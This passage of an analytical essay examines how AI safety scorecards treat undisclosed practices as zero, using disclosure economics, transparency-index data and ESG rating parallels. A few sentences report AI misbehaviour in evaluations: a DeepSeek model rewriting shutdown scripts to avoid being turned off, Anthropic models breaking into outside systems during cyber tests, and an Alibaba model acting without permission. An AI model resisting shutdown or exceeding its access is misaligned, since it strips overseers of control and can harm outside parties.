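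The same card contains a case where an undisclosed practice was in fact absent. xAI states there that it does not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities because governments restrict the relevant information and closely monitor the materials. A rater working in July 2025 would have found nothing on biological or nuclear tests and scored both as zero. By August, the zero for biological tests looked doubtful, but the one for nuclear tests looked correct. The model's safeguards may also have been absent at release, since the anonymous post *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025) records that on July 15, six days after the release, xAI added basic filters on chemical and biological queries.

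DeepSeek's case is less settled. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company had evaluated its models for frontier risks (severe dangers the most advanced models might pose) but had not published the results. Chang and Hsiao point out that the scope and timing of the evaluation were unknown, and that DeepSeek could not be reached for comment. The report is thin evidence because it is consistent with anything from a single afternoon's work to a thorough programme of tests.

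The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek an F for risk assessment in July 2026. Four months later, Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek had commissioned. Concordia AI tested the model in five areas, including cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. Some of the published findings were unflattering. For instance, without guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases to avoid being turned off.

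DeepSeek is no longer silent about such tests, but the assessment doesn't confirm the 2025 report. Concordia AI designed and ran its own tests on a later model, using the same interface as outside users, so its results don't show what DeepSeek's staff had done a year earlier.

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek also published a policy on systemic risks, which requires a committee to approve the release of its more capable models' weights. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes this committee as "newly established", which suggests that DeepSeek had no such body when raters found no sign of one. That inference is tentative, because Liu's Chinese-language report, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026), says only that the company has set up the committee and doesn't say when. The document's title, as Liu gives it, also calls it a summary, so there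 may be a fuller, possibly older policy that outsiders haven't seen.

In 2024, *MIT Technology Review* asked seven AI companies about their safety practices, and all but Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues summarise the answers as showing that companies had taken steps on attacking their own models to find flaws, on watermarking and on safety research. There was less evidence on sharing information, letting outsiders report flaws and public reporting. Either the companies had done less in those areas or they were less willing to talk about them, and the replies don't show which.

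Six out of seven is a high response rate, but it is not an estimate of d, because a company can reply and still leave out a practice it has. Inflection was the one company that did not reply, yet Wang and colleagues later found that it was one of only two whose own documents showed an empowered trust and safety team. If those documents are accurate, anyone who took Inflection's silence to mean it had nothing to describe would have been wrong on that point.

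These cases include about four silences, all from two companies, where later evidence helps show whether the practice existed. xAI had tests in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity by August 2025 at the latest, but no nuclear tests. DeepSeek probably ran early tests in some form but probably had no release committee. Four cases, split evenly between practices that existed and practices that didn't, are far too few to estimate a disclosure rate, let alone a separate rate for each practice.

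The sample is probably also biased. A company under criticism has much more reason to reveal a practice it had kept quiet about than to announce that it never had one. xAI's statement about nuclear tests is an unusual exception. Relying on later revelations is therefore likely to overestimate how often silent companies have a real practice. A fair estimate would require inspecting silent companies chosen at random, which outside raters have no power to do.

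## Whether zero credit makes companies disclose

Scoring undisclosed practices as zero gives companies a reason to publish more. If the reason is strong enough, nearly every company with a practice will disclose it, and most of the remaining zeros will correctly indicate that the practice is absent. Economists worked out the logic of this argument around 1980, and within a few years they had found conditions under which it fails.

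### How silence unravels

Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have safety practices worth 80, 50 and 20 points out of 100. Customers know the three scores but not which company has which. If no company discloses anything, customers treat each one as average, at 50. Alder then gains by publishing proof of its 80. Customers now know that the other two average 35, so Birch gains by publishing its 50. Customers can then work out that Cedar is at 20, although it has published nothing.

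Economists call this chain *unravelling*. Every company but the worst discloses, because customers read silence as bad news.

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) describes a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller can say as little as he likes but cannot lie. If he says there are at least six apples, buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If he says nothing, they should conclude the box is empty. The argument works even if the seller has no competitors. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches a similar conclusion about a salesman whose customers assume that any information he withholds is unfavourable.

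Raters who use the zero-credit rule treat a silent company as these buyers treat a box without a label. The buyers have good reason to be suspicious because any seller with a fuller box would have said so. For the raters' zeros to be accurate, companies with good safety practices must likewise be likely to disclose them. If such companies often keep quiet, a company may well have the practices for which it received a zero.

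### Where the chain stops

Grossman assumed that sellers tell the truth, that disclosure costs nothing and that buyers can check it for free. Later economists dropped some of these assumptions, or other assumptions that his argument needs.

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) added a cost of disclosing. Suppose this cost is equivalent to 20 points for each company. Alder still discloses, because 80 minus 20 is better than being taken for average. Birch would get 30 by disclosing and 35 by staying silent, if customers think a silent company is equally likely to be Birch or Cedar, so it stays silent. Verrecchia showed that managers in this position disclose only news good enough to outweigh the cost. Silence then means a company is below that threshold, which is much less informative than knowing it is the worst.

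Some practices also take a lot of work to explain. Grossman mentions a doctor who has advanced the study of ulcers and might have to give a patient four years' worth of medical training to explain how. The doctor could instead claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, but the patient couldn't check the claim. AI companies similarly have to choose between giving a long technical account of their testing and making a short claim that raters have no reason to believe.

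Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) considers the case where outsiders don't know whether a company has anything to disclose. Suppose that half of all companies have never measured how good their practices are, and that their average score would be 50. The other half have measured, and are equally likely to have found 80, 50 or 20. If every company that found 80 or 50 discloses it, the silent group contains three companies that never measured for every one that found 20. The silent group averages 42.5, so a company that found 20 can be taken for a 42.5 if it stays silent.

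A company always knows whether it has a whistleblowing policy, but it may not know how well its safeguards work. The zero-credit rule gives a zero both to a company with bad results and to one with no results, so a company with bad results gains nothing by appearing not to have measured. This is harsh on a company whose safeguards are good but unmeasured, though it arguably should have measured them anyway.

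Unravelling also fails if readers aren't suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. One player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it or stayed silent. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more when their guesses were accurate, and senders earned more when the guesses were high, so every sender with a number above 1 should have revealed it, and receivers should have guessed 1 whenever the sender stayed silent.

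Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were right on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. This stops the chain of disclosure because, if receivers guess 2 after a silence, a sender with a 1 gains by keeping quiet and a sender with a 2 loses nothing.

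People who follow AI companies seldom learn what a silent company was doing, so they are probably more like the players who never found out the number than like Grossman's buyers. The zero-credit rule helps because a rater can be suspicious of silence on behalf of readers who are not. However, it does not reduce the cost of disclosure, which matters a great deal.

### A penalty for leaving something out

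When a contract leaves something out, a court fills the gap with a default term, usually the one that most people in that position would have wanted. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes instead choose a term that at least one party would dislike, to give that party a reason to state what it wants. This is called a *penalty default*, and it usually makes sense to set it against the party that knows more.

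One of their examples resembles the zero-credit rule. Under American commercial law, if a contract for the sale of goods leaves out the price, a court can supply a reasonable one and enforce the contract. It generally won't enforce a contract that leaves out the quantity, so the default quantity is in effect zero. This default is meant to make the buyer and seller state a quantity, even though no judge believes they intended to trade nothing.

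A rater could defend a zero for silence in the same way, even while believing that the company probably has the practice. The company knows what it does and the rater doesn't, so the zero can serve to put the burden of disclosure on the company rather than to estimate its practices. But a court doesn't present its default as a finding about how much the parties meant to trade, whereas a safety index includes the zero in a score that readers take as a description of the company.

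Penalty defaults also depend on being easy to avoid. Parties to a contract can avoid one by writing in a quantity, which takes a few seconds. But a company that would have to reveal trade secrets to avoid a zero may accept the zero, and readers then learn nothing and get a less accurate score.

### What a company weighs

A simple model shows when the penalty is large enough. Let v be what a point on the scorecard is worth to a company, c the cost of disclosing the practice, and q the fraction of the point that the company gets if it stays silent. Under the zero-credit rule, q = 0. A company that already has the practice ends up with v − c if it discloses and qv if it doesn't, so it discloses only if

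v(1 − q) > c

If v = 10 and c = 3, disclosing leaves the company with v − c = 7 at any q, while silence leaves it with qv. The company therefore discloses at q = 0, where silence would leave it with nothing, and stays silent at q = 0.75, where silence leaves it with 7.5. It switches at q = 0.7, where both options leave it with 7.

Some companies stay silent even when silence earns zero credit. A company with a cost c of 12 does not disclose even at q = 0, while one with a cost of 1 discloses whether q is 0 or 0.75. If companies' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 20, half of the companies with the practice disclose it at q = 0, compared with an eighth at q = 0.75. If 60% of all companies have the practice, lowering q from 0.75 to 0 reduces the probability that a silent company has it from 57% to 43%. Silence is then better evidence that the practice is absent, but in this example 43% of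 the zeros are still wrong.

Wan and colleagues quote Google's explanation that exact figures for computing power could help competitors work out its methods, and that this risk outweighs the benefit of disclosure. Anthropic said it withheld information on 27 of the 100 indicators to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Amazon acknowledged that it doesn't disclose the information for 33 indicators, but didn't give reasons of this kind. These explanations are self-serving and outsiders can't check them, but the companies accepted zeros rather than disclose the information.

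The value of a point, v, is harder to observe and may differ between points. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum ranked fourth to eighth among the 13 companies in the 2025 edition. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, v shrinks once a company is well above the lowest ranks, and further zeros have little effect on what it publishes.

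A company may also avoid the zeros by declining to take part, as several did in the 2025 edition. One said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for firms that sell to businesses, and a third said its team was too busy.

#### Adopting a practice for the sake of the score

A company without the practice has to pay a further cost, k, to adopt it. Assume that it cares only about the score and doesn't lie. It gets qv if it does nothing, because the rater can't distinguish it from a silent company that has the practice. If it adopts the practice and discloses it, it gets v − k − c. It therefore adopts only if

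v(1 − q) > c + k

With v = 10, c = 3 and k = 5, the company gains 2 by adopting the practice at q = 0. At q = 0.75 it gets 7.5 for doing nothing, which is more than the 2 it would get by adopting the practice, so it does nothing. If k is 8, it does nothing even at q = 0. Zero credit can therefore improve what companies do as well as what they publish, but in this example only for practices that cost less than 7.

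A company that wants the practice for reasons other than its score, such as avoiding lawsuits, may adopt it whatever q is. For such a company, the scoring rule affects only whether outsiders hear about the practice.

The rule also gives companies more reason to pretend they have adopted a practice. Suppose the same company could write a convincing document without adopting the practice, and would lose 4 in total by doing so, including the risk of exposure. At q = 0, it would end up with 6 by pretending and 2 by actually adopting the practice. At q = 0.75, it would do better by staying silent than by doing either. Requiring checkable details makes pretending less worthwhile, but it also raises c for honest companies.

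### The rise from 2023 to 2024

The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides the best evidence on how AI companies respond, because its researchers have scored several of the same companies three times. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) used the same 100 indicators and the same standard for awarding a point as the first edition. All eight developers scored in both editions improved, by 19 points on average, with gains ranging from 1 point for OpenAI to 50 for AI21 Labs.

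Much of the rise came from companies releasing new information, on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Without it, the average score in 2024 would have been about 44.

The researchers gave a zero for silence in both editions, so that rule alone can't explain why the scores changed between them, even though the change looks like unravelling. The method also changed. In 2024 the researchers asked the companies for answers instead of searching for documents, then discussed the answers with company staff for several weeks. A company that would never have thought to publish a page about its data workers could now get a point by filling in a box, which greatly reduced c.

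The first set of published zeros may still have embarrassed companies into disclosing more. This could be checked by comparing companies that had been scored before with companies that had not. Raji and Buolamwini made a similar comparison in an earlier study of facial recognition, which Bommasani and colleagues took as a model. Racial and gender disparities had fallen greatly in three systems a year after a first audit criticised them, but were large in two systems new to the audit, so the first audit had apparently made a difference.

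In the transparency index, the six developers that joined in 2024 averaged 57.5, only about one point less than the eight that already had a published score. This suggests that being asked for information affected disclosure more than having been marked down before. But the test isn't clean, because the newcomers had seen the first edition and knew that a blank would score zero. Four of the six also released their model weights openly, and companies that do this tend to score higher.

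The kinds of information companies released fit the model fairly well. Labour had the most new disclosures, mainly because several companies said they didn't use outside data workers, which is about as easy as a disclosure can be. Of the 14 developers, 12 described their models' risks and eight demonstrated them, but only five had published evaluations of unintentional harm and four of intentional harm. Bommasani and colleagues comment that developers sometimes answer only the easiest questions in a group. Either the developers were unwilling to publish the harder answers, which means c was too high, or they had never done the evaluations, which means k was too high.

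Companies also published some new information that earned them no points. AI21 Labs, for example, described the typical internet user when asked who had created its training data. It may have hoped for a point, but some disclosure probably has other motives, since some developers told the researchers that they took part because customers had asked about transparency.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the index "likely contributes" to the improvement, but warn that it is very hard to establish why companies change their behaviour. They cite Kogen (2022), who studied an index that ranked 26 technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression. Kogen read the raters' internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that this index had clearly influenced companies. Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of AI scorecards.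 Even such a study would show the effect of the whole index, including its publicity and meetings, rather than the effect of the zeros alone.

### The fall in 2025

The average fell to 41 in the 2025 edition, mostly because the set of participating companies changed, so the drop doesn't show that most of the earlier progress was lost. The published scores allow two narrower comparisons.

| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
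|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in each edition (14, then 13) | 58 | 41 | −17 |
| The nine in both editions | 55 | 49 | −6 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports both times | 56 | 54 | −2 |

The five developers that dropped out after 2024 had averaged about 63 points, and the four that replaced them, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged less than 22. Among the nine that stayed, Anthropic and Mistral had written their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and Mistral's score fell by 37 points. The average for the other seven hardly changed because IBM's score rose by 31 points, but five of the seven scores fell, including Meta's, which dropped by 29.

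The questions had changed as well. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators as they were. They wrote 55 new ones and altered, split or merged old ones to make the other 36. Some changes made points harder to earn, such as requiring a company to publish its code and prompts to get credit for an evaluation that outsiders can reproduce. Others made points easier to earn, such as asking about the five largest sources of data instead of all of them. Nobody has rescored the 2024 reports under the 2025 questions, so it is impossible to tell how much of even the two-point fall reflects a change in disclosure.

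Individual answers are better evidence, and some companies did become less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (fragments of text), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. In 2025, neither company gave this information for its newer model. Meta had earlier reported both the type and number of chips it used (16,000), but for Llama 4 it gave only the type and the total hours of use. It also published no technical report for Llama 4, and no list of restricted behaviours like the one it had published for Llama 2.

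Mistral's case is different because its score changed with a decision about its product. It had earned a point in 2024 for releasing its model's weights, and it lost the point because its 2025 flagship was a closed model. That hardly counts as a withdrawn disclosure.

These companies knew they would score zero for withholding information they had disclosed a year earlier, so either the point mattered less to them or disclosure now had more drawbacks. Wan and colleagues link the reversals to AI's change from a research field into a commercial market, and they note that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. This would explain AI21 Labs' silence about its data better than OpenAI's silence about its computing provider. OpenAI had previously named the provider in two words, and its staff may not have thought the point was worth discussing.

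Among the six companies that have appeared in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-last. The rule was the same throughout, so zero credit alone can't explain why Meta disclosed so much in 2023.

The researchers do claim a direct effect on one safety practice, the protection of model weights. Wang and colleagues had found that 11 of 16 companies disclosed nothing about it. In 2025, Wan and colleagues found sufficient disclosures from eight of 13, and they say this is partly because their index led some companies to publish new information. They dealt with the companies directly, so they are in a good position to know. But the two counts differ in their companies, dates and standards of evidence, so we can't use them to calculate the size of the effect.

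### Whistleblowing policies

The rule ought to work well for whistleblowing policies. A company that has one has already written it down, so publishing it takes little effort, and outsiders can easily check whether the company has done so.

The Future of Life Institute asked about these policies in its 2025 and 2026 surveys. In July 2025 it reported that only one of the seven companies it graded, OpenAI, had published its full policy. OpenAI did so because of press reports about the restrictive agreements it had asked departing employees to sign. Of the other six companies, Anthropic had published a policy by July 2026, while Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai had not.

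Anthropic had several possible reasons to publish. Wan and colleagues added an indicator on whistleblower protection to their own index in 2025. That September, California passed a law protecting whistleblowers at large AI developers. A campaign group, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, was also calling on companies to publish their policies. The order of events is consistent with the survey having had some influence, but equally consistent with any of these other influences.

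The survey had a more visible effect. In their answers, Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed some details of policies they had not published. As with the transparency index in 2024, companies told outsiders more when someone sent them a form with specific questions. But because those details could count towards their grades, the two companies had less to gain by publishing the policies in full.

Raters could run a fairly simple experiment to separate the effect of asking from the effect of scoring blanks as zero. They would send every company the same new questions and announce in advance that a blank would count as zero on a randomly chosen half of the questions and as "unknown" on the rest. If companies answered noticeably more questions in the zero-scored half, the zeros would be the likely reason. None of these scorecards has tried this, and each has treated silence the same way for every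 company it asked.

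## Which companies gain and lose from the rule

If two companies have the same safety practices, the zero-credit rule gives the higher score to the one that publishes more about them, an effect called *documentation bias*.

Scores alone can't show how large the bias is, because a group's average score is roughly p × d, the share of the practices that its companies have times its disclosure rate. The ratio between the scores of groups A and B is then

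S_A / S_B = (p_A / p_B) × (d_A / d_B)

If group A averages 60% and group B averages 30%, group A may have twice as many of the practices, the same number but twice the disclosure rate, or about 1.4 times as many practices and 1.4 times the disclosure rate. Any gap between two groups may therefore reflect more than disclosure, because the companies with more documents may also do more for safety.

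### What makes a company easy to score

Answering 100 questions about a model takes staff time. Wan and colleagues gave companies several weeks to collect information from different teams and decide what to release. A company with a policy department can handle this work, while a small one may have to take people off their main jobs.

The scores in the 2025 transparency index show little of the advantage that large companies ought to get from the rule. Wan and colleagues report averages of 46.4 for established technology firms and 35.6 for startups, but the first figure leaves out xAI, which they list as an established firm. With xAI included, the final scores average 41.0 for established firms and 40.4 for startups. The researchers thank seven people at Google and two at AI21 Labs, yet AI21 Labs scored 66 and Google 41.

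Knowing what the rater wants probably helps a company's score more than size does. Wan and colleagues note that almost every answer from IBM copied the format of the sample answers that came with the indicators. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. All seven companies that wrote their own reports had taken part the year before, so they had learned which kinds of answer earn a point. A newcomer with the same practices would have to guess, or learn from its draft scores.

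Companies with fewer commercial secrets to protect can also document their work more easily. IBM and Writer, the two highest scorers, are the only companies that disclosed what their models cost to build. Both sums were modest, at about $10 million for IBM's and $7–8 million for Writer's. According to Wan and colleagues, the developers that disclose least about computing power are those whose models are thought to use the most of it. If that is right, the rule favours companies with cheaper models, and those models may also pose the least risk of catastrophe.

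### Companies that wrote their own reports

The seven companies that wrote their own reports for the 2025 index averaged 54.1 points, and the six whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25.0. Without IBM, the first group still averages 47.3.

Wan and colleagues think the main reason is that companies can put information in a report that outsiders would struggle to find or could not find. The scores by subject fit this explanation. On 59% of the indicators about building a model, such as its training data and computing power, only companies that wrote their own reports scored a point. The share was 17% for indicators on the model itself, including its risks, and 22% for those on how people use it. The advantage of writing a report is therefore largest on subjects that have little to do with safety, so it might be smaller on a safety index.

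The rival explanation is that companies willing to write a report are more open in general. The researchers tested this with six indicators on which a company can score only by having released something in public, such as its model's weights. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 of these six points, and the others averaged 3.5. Every company got two of the points, for publishing its terms of use and a log of changes to the model, so the averages on the other four indicators are 2.6 and 1.5. That gap of about 27 percentage points is nearly as wide as the gap of 29 on the whole index.

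With only four indicators and 13 companies, any conclusion is tentative, but the data suggest that general openness could account for much more of the gap than the first comparison implies. Sorting the companies by whom they sell to and how much they cooperated also suggests this.

| Part in the 2025 transparency index | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a report, sells mainly to businesses | AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM, Writer | 68.0 |
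| Wrote a report, serves consumers | Google, Meta, OpenAI | 35.7 |
| Wrote no report, but responded to its draft scores | Anthropic, DeepSeek | 39.0 |
| Did neither | Alibaba, Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 18.0 |

The advantage of writing a report goes mostly to companies that sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risks when they build products with it. Among companies that serve consumers, those that wrote a report scored slightly lower on average than the two that only responded to the researchers' drafts. Responding can raise a score substantially, and AI21 Labs gained 19 points at that stage, more than any other company. But companies with more to show may be more likely to respond.

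These differences do harm when readers treat the scores as a measure of safety. Someone using this table to find the safest supplier would probably rank IBM far above Anthropic, although much of IBM's lead comes from what it disclosed about data and computing power.

### Members of the Frontier Model Forum

Wang and colleagues found an even wider gap between Forum members (74.4%) and the other White House signatories (40.7%). The lowest-scoring members, Amazon and Meta (66.7%), still scored higher than IBM (53.3%), the highest-scoring non-member.

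Companies earned some of these points directly by joining the Forum. One indicator measures whether a company belongs to a body that shares information about risks, and seven companies passed, mostly because they were Forum members. But this is only one of 30 indicators, so it can explain at most 3.3 of the 33.7 points between the groups, and the rest of the gap needs another explanation.

Comparing early with late signatories is almost the same as comparing Forum members with non-members, so it adds little evidence. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 were the six Forum members and Inflection, which scored 36.7%. Whatever explains the members' high scores also explains most of the early signatories' lead.

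The members' score is 1.83 times that of the other companies. If members had 1.4 times as many of the practices, their disclosure rate would need to be only about 1.3 times as high to produce this ratio. A difference in practices of that size is plausible, because the members include the developers of some of the most capable models, who have more reason to test for severe dangers. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to show that they had tried to provoke dangerous behaviour in every risk area that the White House listed. They were also the only two with government testing agreements, which a company can't get just by describing its practices well.

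The members' lead on the White House promises is harder to attribute to a general talent for documentation because the five members in the 2025 transparency index averaged 38.4 points, slightly below the other eight companies' 42.1. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs account for the non-members' higher average, as the other five averaged only 20.8. Both scorecards give zero for undisclosed practices, so the advantage a company gets from documentation must depend on which questions are asked. OpenAI came first among the White House signatories but scored 35 out of 100 for transparency, while IBM did much better on transparency than on the promises.

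Wan and colleagues found that the members did considerably worse than other companies on indicators about how they build models and slightly better on those about how people use them. Many of the points in the second group are for published policies, such as rules on acceptable use, and the researchers think that members have more resources to develop such policies. Documentation bias is therefore likely to favour members most on scorecards that mainly cover policies.

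### Companies in China

Chinese companies publish fewer voluntary commitments partly because their main duties are to the state. The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation, which lists binding duties to file algorithms with the authorities, assess security before release, label AI-generated content and keep records of where training data came from. Penalties can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. A company can file all the required papers without publishing any of them, so a rater who counts only public documents may give it zeros for duties it has met.

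The guide leaves reviewers to decide whether a company is more likely to honour its own voluntary promise or a government standard that has not yet taken effect. Giving reviewers this context is a sensible way to reduce the bias, but according to the guide, no binding national rule in China explicitly covers the most severe risks from advanced AI. Knowing the law can therefore help a reviewer judge how a company labels content, but it is little help in judging whether the company tests for biological weapons. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai all got an F for risk assessment, and their legal duties give no strong reason to raise that grade.

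Grades in another domain, Current Harms, provide a rough check, because four of its nine indicators are safety tests that outsiders can run without the company's help. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai both got a C− there, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta's D−. On governance, where reviewers depend on documents, Alibaba Cloud got a D− and Z.ai an F, while Meta got a D+. This pattern would make sense if the two Chinese companies do more than they document, but a company with weak governance can also train a well-behaved model. DeepSeek did badly in both domains, so documentation bias is a less convincing explanation for its low grade, even allowing for the risk tests it reportedly ran and never published.

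Language is another possible source of bias. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their English searches may have missed information about companies outside the United States, so a Chinese-speaking team member ran extra searches for Alibaba and DeepSeek. They also say that some of their indicators may assume Western arrangements, for example in how a company coordinates with its government.

In the scores published by Stanford CRFM, the two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, averaged 29, compared with 43 for the nine American ones. However, neither Chinese company wrote its own report. The other four companies that didn't write their own, three American and one French, averaged 23. Alibaba and DeepSeek had released their models' weights and those four had not, so this comparison doesn't rule out a bias against the Chinese companies. It does show that much of the gap between the countries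 could come from which companies wrote their own reports.

### Evidence from environmental and social ratings

With only 13 or 16 companies, researchers can't separate the effects of size, country and business model. Environmental, social and governance (ESG) raters have faced the same problem for longer and with thousands of companies. Investors use ESG scores to choose shares, and the scores rely largely on what companies report about themselves.

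In *The Influence of Firm Size on the ESG Score*, Drempetic, Klein and Zwergel (2020) studied ESG ratings from the ASSET4 database, which used 157 active indicators. They found that a company's score rose with its size, its resources for providing data and the amount of data available about it. They attribute this to legitimacy, the need to appear acceptable to the public, which could lead companies to behave better, report more or both. They therefore ask whether the scores favor large companies that have the resources to report, without giving investors the information they want.

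The treatment of missing data can create such an advantage even if all companies behave alike. Refinitiv, which took over ASSET4, assigns the worst possible performance when a company doesn't report a figure. Suppose a large and a small company both deserve 60 out of 100 on every question, but the large one reports on 90% of the questions and the small one on 50%. If unreported questions score zero, the companies get 54 and 30, a 24-point gap due entirely to reporting.

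Refinitiv said it had minimised the size bias. *Size bias in refinitiv ESG data* (Dobrick, Klein and Zwergel, 2023) repeated the earlier analysis on the newer database and found that the bias was still there. *Size Bias in Refinitiv Datasets*, a summary of this research by the asset manager Mirova, adds that the bias had grown since 2019. The researchers measured size by employees, assets, market value and revenue, so the finding doesn't depend on one definition of a large company.

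Raters' choices can also change scores across a whole market. *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?* (2024) examines 6,149 companies and a change in Refinitiv's scoring that lowered most of their scores. Refinitiv also changed how it treated company size, but that change doesn't explain the general fall.

*Evaluating ESG performance* (2024) also reports higher scores for larger companies, in a sample of 4,525 American firms. *The influence of firm size on ESG score controlling for ratings agency* (2022) compares several rating agencies and finds that larger companies score higher at all of them, but by different amounts. Within many combinations of agency and industry, there is no significant relationship. The variation between agencies suggests that their methods create part of the gap, since one would expect them to agree more closely if large companies simply behaved better. It isn't proof,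 because the agencies may measure different things.

A rating can avoid favouring companies with large reporting departments. *Sustainability Matters* examines scores for how well companies' activities fit the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, and finds that larger companies score lower, but by an amount too small to matter. Companies in emerging markets score marginally higher than those in developed ones, and the results hold after allowing for companies' capacity to disclose data. These scores may avoid this bias partly because they measure something different from ordinary ESG scores, so AI raters can't assume that the same method would work for them.

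The ESG studies show that when a rater believes it has corrected a bias, that belief needs checking. Dobrick and colleagues could check Refinitiv's correction because the database covers so many companies. The Future of Life Institute has only nine grades, too few for the same analysis to give a clear answer. The ESG studies don't show that large AI companies have an unfair advantage, and the transparency index gives little sign of one.

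### Bad events, where silence pays

A company that discloses nothing gets the worst score on an indicator of good practice, but it can get the best score on an indicator that counts harmful incidents. In both cases, the rater assumes that what the company hasn't disclosed doesn't exist.

The problem is worse when finding an incident takes effort. Suppose company A has 10 incidents in a year, looks hard, finds eight and reports them all. Company B has 30, finds six because it hardly looks, and reports one. A rater who counts reports would conclude that A had more incidents, although B had three times as many. A could also improve its record immediately if it stopped looking for incidents.

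In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A simple count of disclosed incidents would rank it below a company that had similar incidents but never looked for them.

Silence protects a company less when outsiders can see the harm. The Future of Life Institute added an indicator on major safety incidents to its 2026 edition, and its reviewers lowered the grades of several companies that had done well on safety tests. Much of the evidence came from court cases and the press, including wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI and Google and a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. These companies couldn't have kept such cases off their records by publishing less. Silence protects a company much more when a test fails or a model misbehaves internally, because outsiders may never find out.

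Public attention is also uneven. A company with hundreds of millions of users, in a country with an active press and open courts, will probably have more recorded incidents than a less visible company whose products are equally dangerous. The large American companies that gain from having staff to write policies may lose some of that advantage where scores depend on recorded incidents.

Raters can partly correct for this by crediting companies that disclose bad news. The institute's reviewers praised Alibaba Cloud for disclosing its models' tendency to act against their instructions or users' interests, and said it had "properly addressed" an incident in which its AI acted without permission. Wan and colleagues go further, giving one point for disclosing major security incidents and another for disclosing misuse. That is reasonable on a transparency index, which doesn't penalize companies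 for the number of incidents.

On the institute's index, disclosing a serious incident can raise a company's grade in Information Sharing, which has an indicator on reporting such incidents, and lower its grade in Current Harms, which counts the record of incidents. Because the index has no fixed weights, a company can't calculate the overall effect before deciding whether to disclose. Only a few of the 37 indicators concern incidents, so a company that publishes nothing still loses far more on the other indicators than it gains by withholding incidents. But a company that publishes its policies and withholds its incidents could score higher than one that publishes both.

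### Is documentation itself a safety practice?

Defenders of the rule have a good reply to the charge of documentation bias, which is that writing things down is part of being safe, so companies that document more deserve higher scores. If a company sets out in advance which test results would stop a release, its managers will find it harder to explain away a bad result. Written procedures also remain when the people who designed them leave. Published ones let outsiders find mistakes and customers learn what a model shouldn't be used for.

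This reply is completely convincing for practices that consist of publishing something. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) notes that Google was significantly late in releasing the model card for Gemini 2.5, which led British lawmakers to question whether it had kept its public commitments. A zero for the missing card would have been fair during the delay, because customers had to do without it however well Google had tested the model.

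The reply is weaker for practices that work inside a company. Larkfield, the invented company that publishes nothing, could have hundreds of pages of internal test reports and written rules on when to hold back a model. Its staff would get most of the benefits of documentation, and the company would lack only outside scrutiny, but it would still score zero. Publishing can even weaken some practices, such as a large technology company's security measures if it reveals too much detail.

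A good policy doesn't guarantee good conduct. The Future of Life Institute describes Meta's scores for the quality of its whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but says the company undermined the policy by enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising it. The policy was still useful because it gave reviewers a standard against which to judge Meta's conduct. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which had published their policies, scored at or near zero on subjects such as how they would investigate a complaint, and reviewers could identify those weaknesses only because they could read the policies. Disclosure therefore makes a company easier to hold to account, but a company's failure to publish its policy doesn't show that it treats whistleblowers worse.

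The size of the penalty is also a problem. Suppose 30% of a practice's value comes from publishing it and 70% from the work itself. A company that does the work but publishes nothing would deserve 0.7 out of 1 on that indicator if the rater could see everything, but the zero-credit rule gives it 0. The value of documentation is a reason to deduct 0.3, but deducting the remaining 0.7 requires a different argument.

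A scorecard can instead reward documentation separately. The Future of Life Institute's scorecard already includes information sharing as one of six equally weighted domains. If Larkfield got an F there and deserved an A in the other five, its average would be 3.3, which is a B+. If reviewers also treated its undisclosed practices as absent in the other five, the same missing documents would lower its grade in all six domains, and it would get an F overall.

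## Security measures that companies keep secret

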